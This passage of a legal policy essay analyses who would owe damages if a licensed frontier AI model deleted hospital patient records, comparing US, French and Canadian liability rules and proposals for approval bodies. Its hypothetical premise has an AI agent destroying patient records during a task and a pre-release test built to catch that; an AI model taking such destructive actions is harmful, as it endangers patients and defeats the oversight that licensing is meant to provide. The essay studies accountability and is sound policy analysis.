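Now suppose Congress has banned the release of frontier models without a licence, and the agency may not grant one until it has received the results of certain tests. In one test, the model works on a simulated hospital network 20 times. If it deletes patient records even once, it fails and cannot be licensed. The developer never sends the results of this test, and the agency grants the licence anyway.

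The discretionary-function exception would not protect the agency. In *Berkovitz* the Supreme Court held that officials had "no discretion to issue a license without first receiving the required test data", so the agency could not defend skipping the test as sensible policy.

The families would still need to show a duty under state law. *Berkovitz* offers little help there because the Supreme Court never considered the question. The trial court had found a valid state-law claim, and the government did not seek an immediate appeal on that point. The Federal Tort Claims Act applies the law of the place where the negligent act or omission occurred, which here would be wherever officials granted the licence. All the American families would therefore start from the same state's law.

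Their best argument, under section 324A of the *Restatement*, would be that a careless licence exposed patients to a model the law had kept off the market. Many courts would probably accept this for the deaths and injuries, but the rule covers only physical harm, so the hospitals could not use it to recover their lost income.

Causation would depend on how many times the test had to run. If the model deletes the records in 6 per cent of runs, it has a 29 per cent chance (0.94^20) of completing 20 runs without a deletion, so the missing test had a 71 per cent chance of catching the fault. Civil courts usually require causation to be more likely than not, so the families would succeed. If the statute had required only ten runs, the chance would have been 46 per cent and they would probably have lost, although the agency would have broken the rule just as clearly.

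The government would then owe money to the American patients, who get $800 million of their $2 billion from the developer. If state law makes wrongdoers jointly and severally liable, the government might have to pay the remaining $1.2 billion. Under proportionate liability, an agency would owe $400 million if a judge held it 20 per cent responsible.

The families could also complain that the agency ignored the clinics' reports and left the licence in force. In *Berkovitz*, the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether the exception protects a failure to revoke a licence. The exception probably would protect that failure unless the statute said when the agency had to revoke a licence.

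### A deadline and a cap

Suppose instead that the statute gives the agency 30 days to decide, tells it to refuse any model that poses an unreasonable risk, and caps the developer's liability at $5 billion. The 30 days match the limit on government access in the June 2026 order. The lobbying firm BGR expected some disagreement about that length but called the voluntary scheme a workable starting point (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

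The agency runs the same hospital test, although the statute does not require it. Each run takes three days. By day 30 the model has completed ten runs without deleting anything, and officials approve it.

Immunity would also bar this claim, because officials must use judgment to decide whether a risk is unreasonable and how much evidence to gather in 30 days. The government could add that the Federal Tort Claims Act protects employees who take due care in carrying out a statute, and that its officials carefully met the deadline. The deadline is the only definite rule they could have broken, and breaking it would have delayed the release.

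The families would probably lose on causation too, because the ten unfinished runs had only a 46 per cent chance of exposing the fault. Officials could have finished them by day 60, within the 90 days proposed in the first draft of the June order. But Congress set the deadline, and nobody can win damages from Congress for setting a bad deadline.

The cap also reduces what victims get from the developer, which now pays 25 cents on the dollar. American patients get $500 million from it, down from $800 million. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would instead make it easier to sue developers. The draft could help victims prove their claims, but it would not add to the developer's $8 billion.

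| | Voluntary review | Licence requiring test results | 30-day deadline and cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Claim stops here | Does not apply | Claim stops here |
| Duty to patients | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable |
| Chance that the missing step would have prevented the accident | Unknown, because officials could only object | 71 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Developer pays all victims | $8 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion |
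| Government pays American patients | Nothing | $400 million to $1.2 billion | Nothing |

### The same accident under other tests

A French administrative court would ask only whether officials had committed an ordinary fault. Licensing the model without the required results resembles renewing the permit for chlordecone without the residue tests. Approving it on day 30 with half the runs missing might also be a fault. The 46 per cent chance would not necessarily defeat the claim, because in medical cases these courts compensate patients for losing a chance to avoid harm. If they did the same here, the families might receive 46 per cent of their loss. The worst-hit families could also use the *La Fleurette* rule to claim the money they lost because of the cap, unless the legislature had excluded compensation. Under voluntary review, the claim would depend on the clinics' reports and on whether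 officials had the power to act on them. The three-week delay is short compared with the ten years in the Mediator case.

A Canadian court would probably reject the claim over voluntary review, finding that the officials owed patients no duty of care. The officials dealt with the company and not with patients, much as Canadian officials had dealt with tobacco companies. Under the licensing statutes, the court would look at who made the decision and how, to judge whether it was core policy. An official who overlooked a missing file was not making core policy, and perhaps a team that ran out of time was not either. The claim over the team's mistake would still fail on causation, since Canadian courts normally require proof that the harm was more likely than not avoidable.

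Under a treaty like the Space Liability Convention, none of these distinctions would matter. The United States would owe Canada compensation for its dead and injured no matter how careful the officials had been, though perhaps not for its hospitals' lost income. The 110 American families would get nothing from such a treaty because they are nationals of the responsible state.

The Federal Tort Claims Act has the opposite gap. It excludes claims arising in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that this depends on where the injury happened, so the Canadian families would have no claim under the Act in any of the three settings. LSU notes that the Act also does not allow strict liability, even for extremely dangerous activities. Canada might not have been able to test the model itself either. Conner considers it an open question whether the secret framework stops developers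 from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Who benefits from vague criteria

A government is better protected from lawsuits when its criteria for approving a model are vaguer. Only the agency that had to obtain definite test results pays damages, although it was not clearly the most careless. Under voluntary review, an official faced no liability despite having read a memo describing the fault.

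This gives a government a reason to promise little. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that developers may avoid investigating and disclosing risks because the evidence could help someone sue them. He concludes that liability after an accident is not enough, and that government institutions or neutral experts must check developers' precautions beforehand. But those checkers may also prefer not to write things down.

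A definite rule helps victims only if it concerns safety. The 30-day deadline was perfectly definite, and it made the accident more likely.

New powers alone would do little to change this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. If the government could block a model, an official who read the memo could no longer say that the decision belonged to the company. But the official would still be immune unless the law specified when to use that power.

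Vague approval criteria expose the government to suits from developers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a system of prior approval could survive in American courts. If models or their outputs count as speech, a licensing system may need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government may have to justify each refusal. A statute that let officials block any model they thought unsafe could therefore fail a developer's challenge while protecting the same officials from the families' suits.

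### Proposals for the bodies that approve models

**Binding criteria** would help the families most. Mark and Scher think an agency would have to set precise criteria and support them with evidence, or courts would strike them down. Bullock wants Congress to let the government's AI testing centre write binding rules, because he thinks improvised, case-by-case decisions can never be as effective or as legitimate. In the invented case, the deletion the tester saw would have counted as a failed test, and the developer could not have sold the model until it fixed the problem.

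The main objection is that criteria go out of date quickly. On the usual timetable for a major federal rule, as Mark and Scher describe it, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposal, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about that long after announcing Mythos. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many earlier legal thresholds would have missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main stage.

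Mark and Scher suggest that Congress exempt the agency from White House review, and note that it could also waive public comment. That would save months, but without public comment, people would lose their chance to object to a weak rule. It may be better for the statute to forbid the agency from granting a licence until it has results from every test on its current list, and to let the agency's scientists update that list. The agency would still breach its duty if it skipped a listed test. An agency worried about lawsuits might keep the list short, so an outside body should be able to add to it.

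Ball would avoid government criteria altogether. Developers could choose to join a private, government-authorised certification body and in return be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to keep them from being lenient to win developers. This protection probably would not cover the hospital accident, because the contractor gave the agent an ordinary instruction. But if the certifier had missed the fault, the families would have even less of a government decision to challenge.

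A requirement to publish reasons and test results would have forced the official to explain why the memo did not matter. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure when the government restricts a model, but nobody restricted this one, so the rule would have to cover approvals as well. Detailed results of hacking tests could help attackers, so the agency could keep its methods secret and publish only which tests a model had taken, whether it had passed and why officials let it go ahead. Publishing a policy reason might strengthen the government's immunity, but it would also help Congress and voters judge the decision.

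**Court review of approvals** could apply to decisions that people cannot challenge by suing for damages. The Center for American Progress and Mark and Scher discuss review mainly as a protection for developers, but Congress could also let people whom a model might endanger seek it. Courts can cancel an agency's decision if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", a test that Mark and Scher quote from a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. Approving the model with half the hospital runs unfinished might fail that test, even though the families could not get damages for it. But a patients' group would have had to sue within six months of the release and show, before anyone had been hurt, that the model threatened its own members. Rival developers could also use such suits to delay each other.

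**Separating promotion from testing** is part of the draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026. It would have moved the testing centre out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate, and authorised $100 million a year for the centre. Staff with their own budget might have acted on the memo. But the Commerce Department would have kept a large role in writing the rules, and Bullock doubts that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would make safety a priority. Breaking up the offshore drilling regulator also changed less than supporters hoped.

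**A limited waiver of immunity** for failing to follow mandatory steps has its closest precedents outside AI. Congress removed the discretionary-function exception for Camp Lejeune claims, and Harvey has proposed narrowing it for federal police. A waiver that covered only mandatory steps would add little to *Berkovitz*, which already lets such claims past the exception. It would be more useful if it also covered people injured abroad and created a federal duty to the people at risk, so that the families did not have to rely on one state's law. The main objection is that an agency would respond by writing fewer mandatory steps. Congress could prevent that by putting the most important ones in the statute.

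**A fund that developers pay for** would help in all three settings, because the families would not have to prove that the government made a mistake. Haykel's preferred model is the federal oil spill fund. If five developers each paid $500 million a year, the fund would need almost five years to collect the $12 billion that this developer could not pay. It could cover the American patients' $1.2 billion shortfall after about six months, so it should pay for deaths and injuries first. The main objection is still that nobody has the data to charge riskier developers more.
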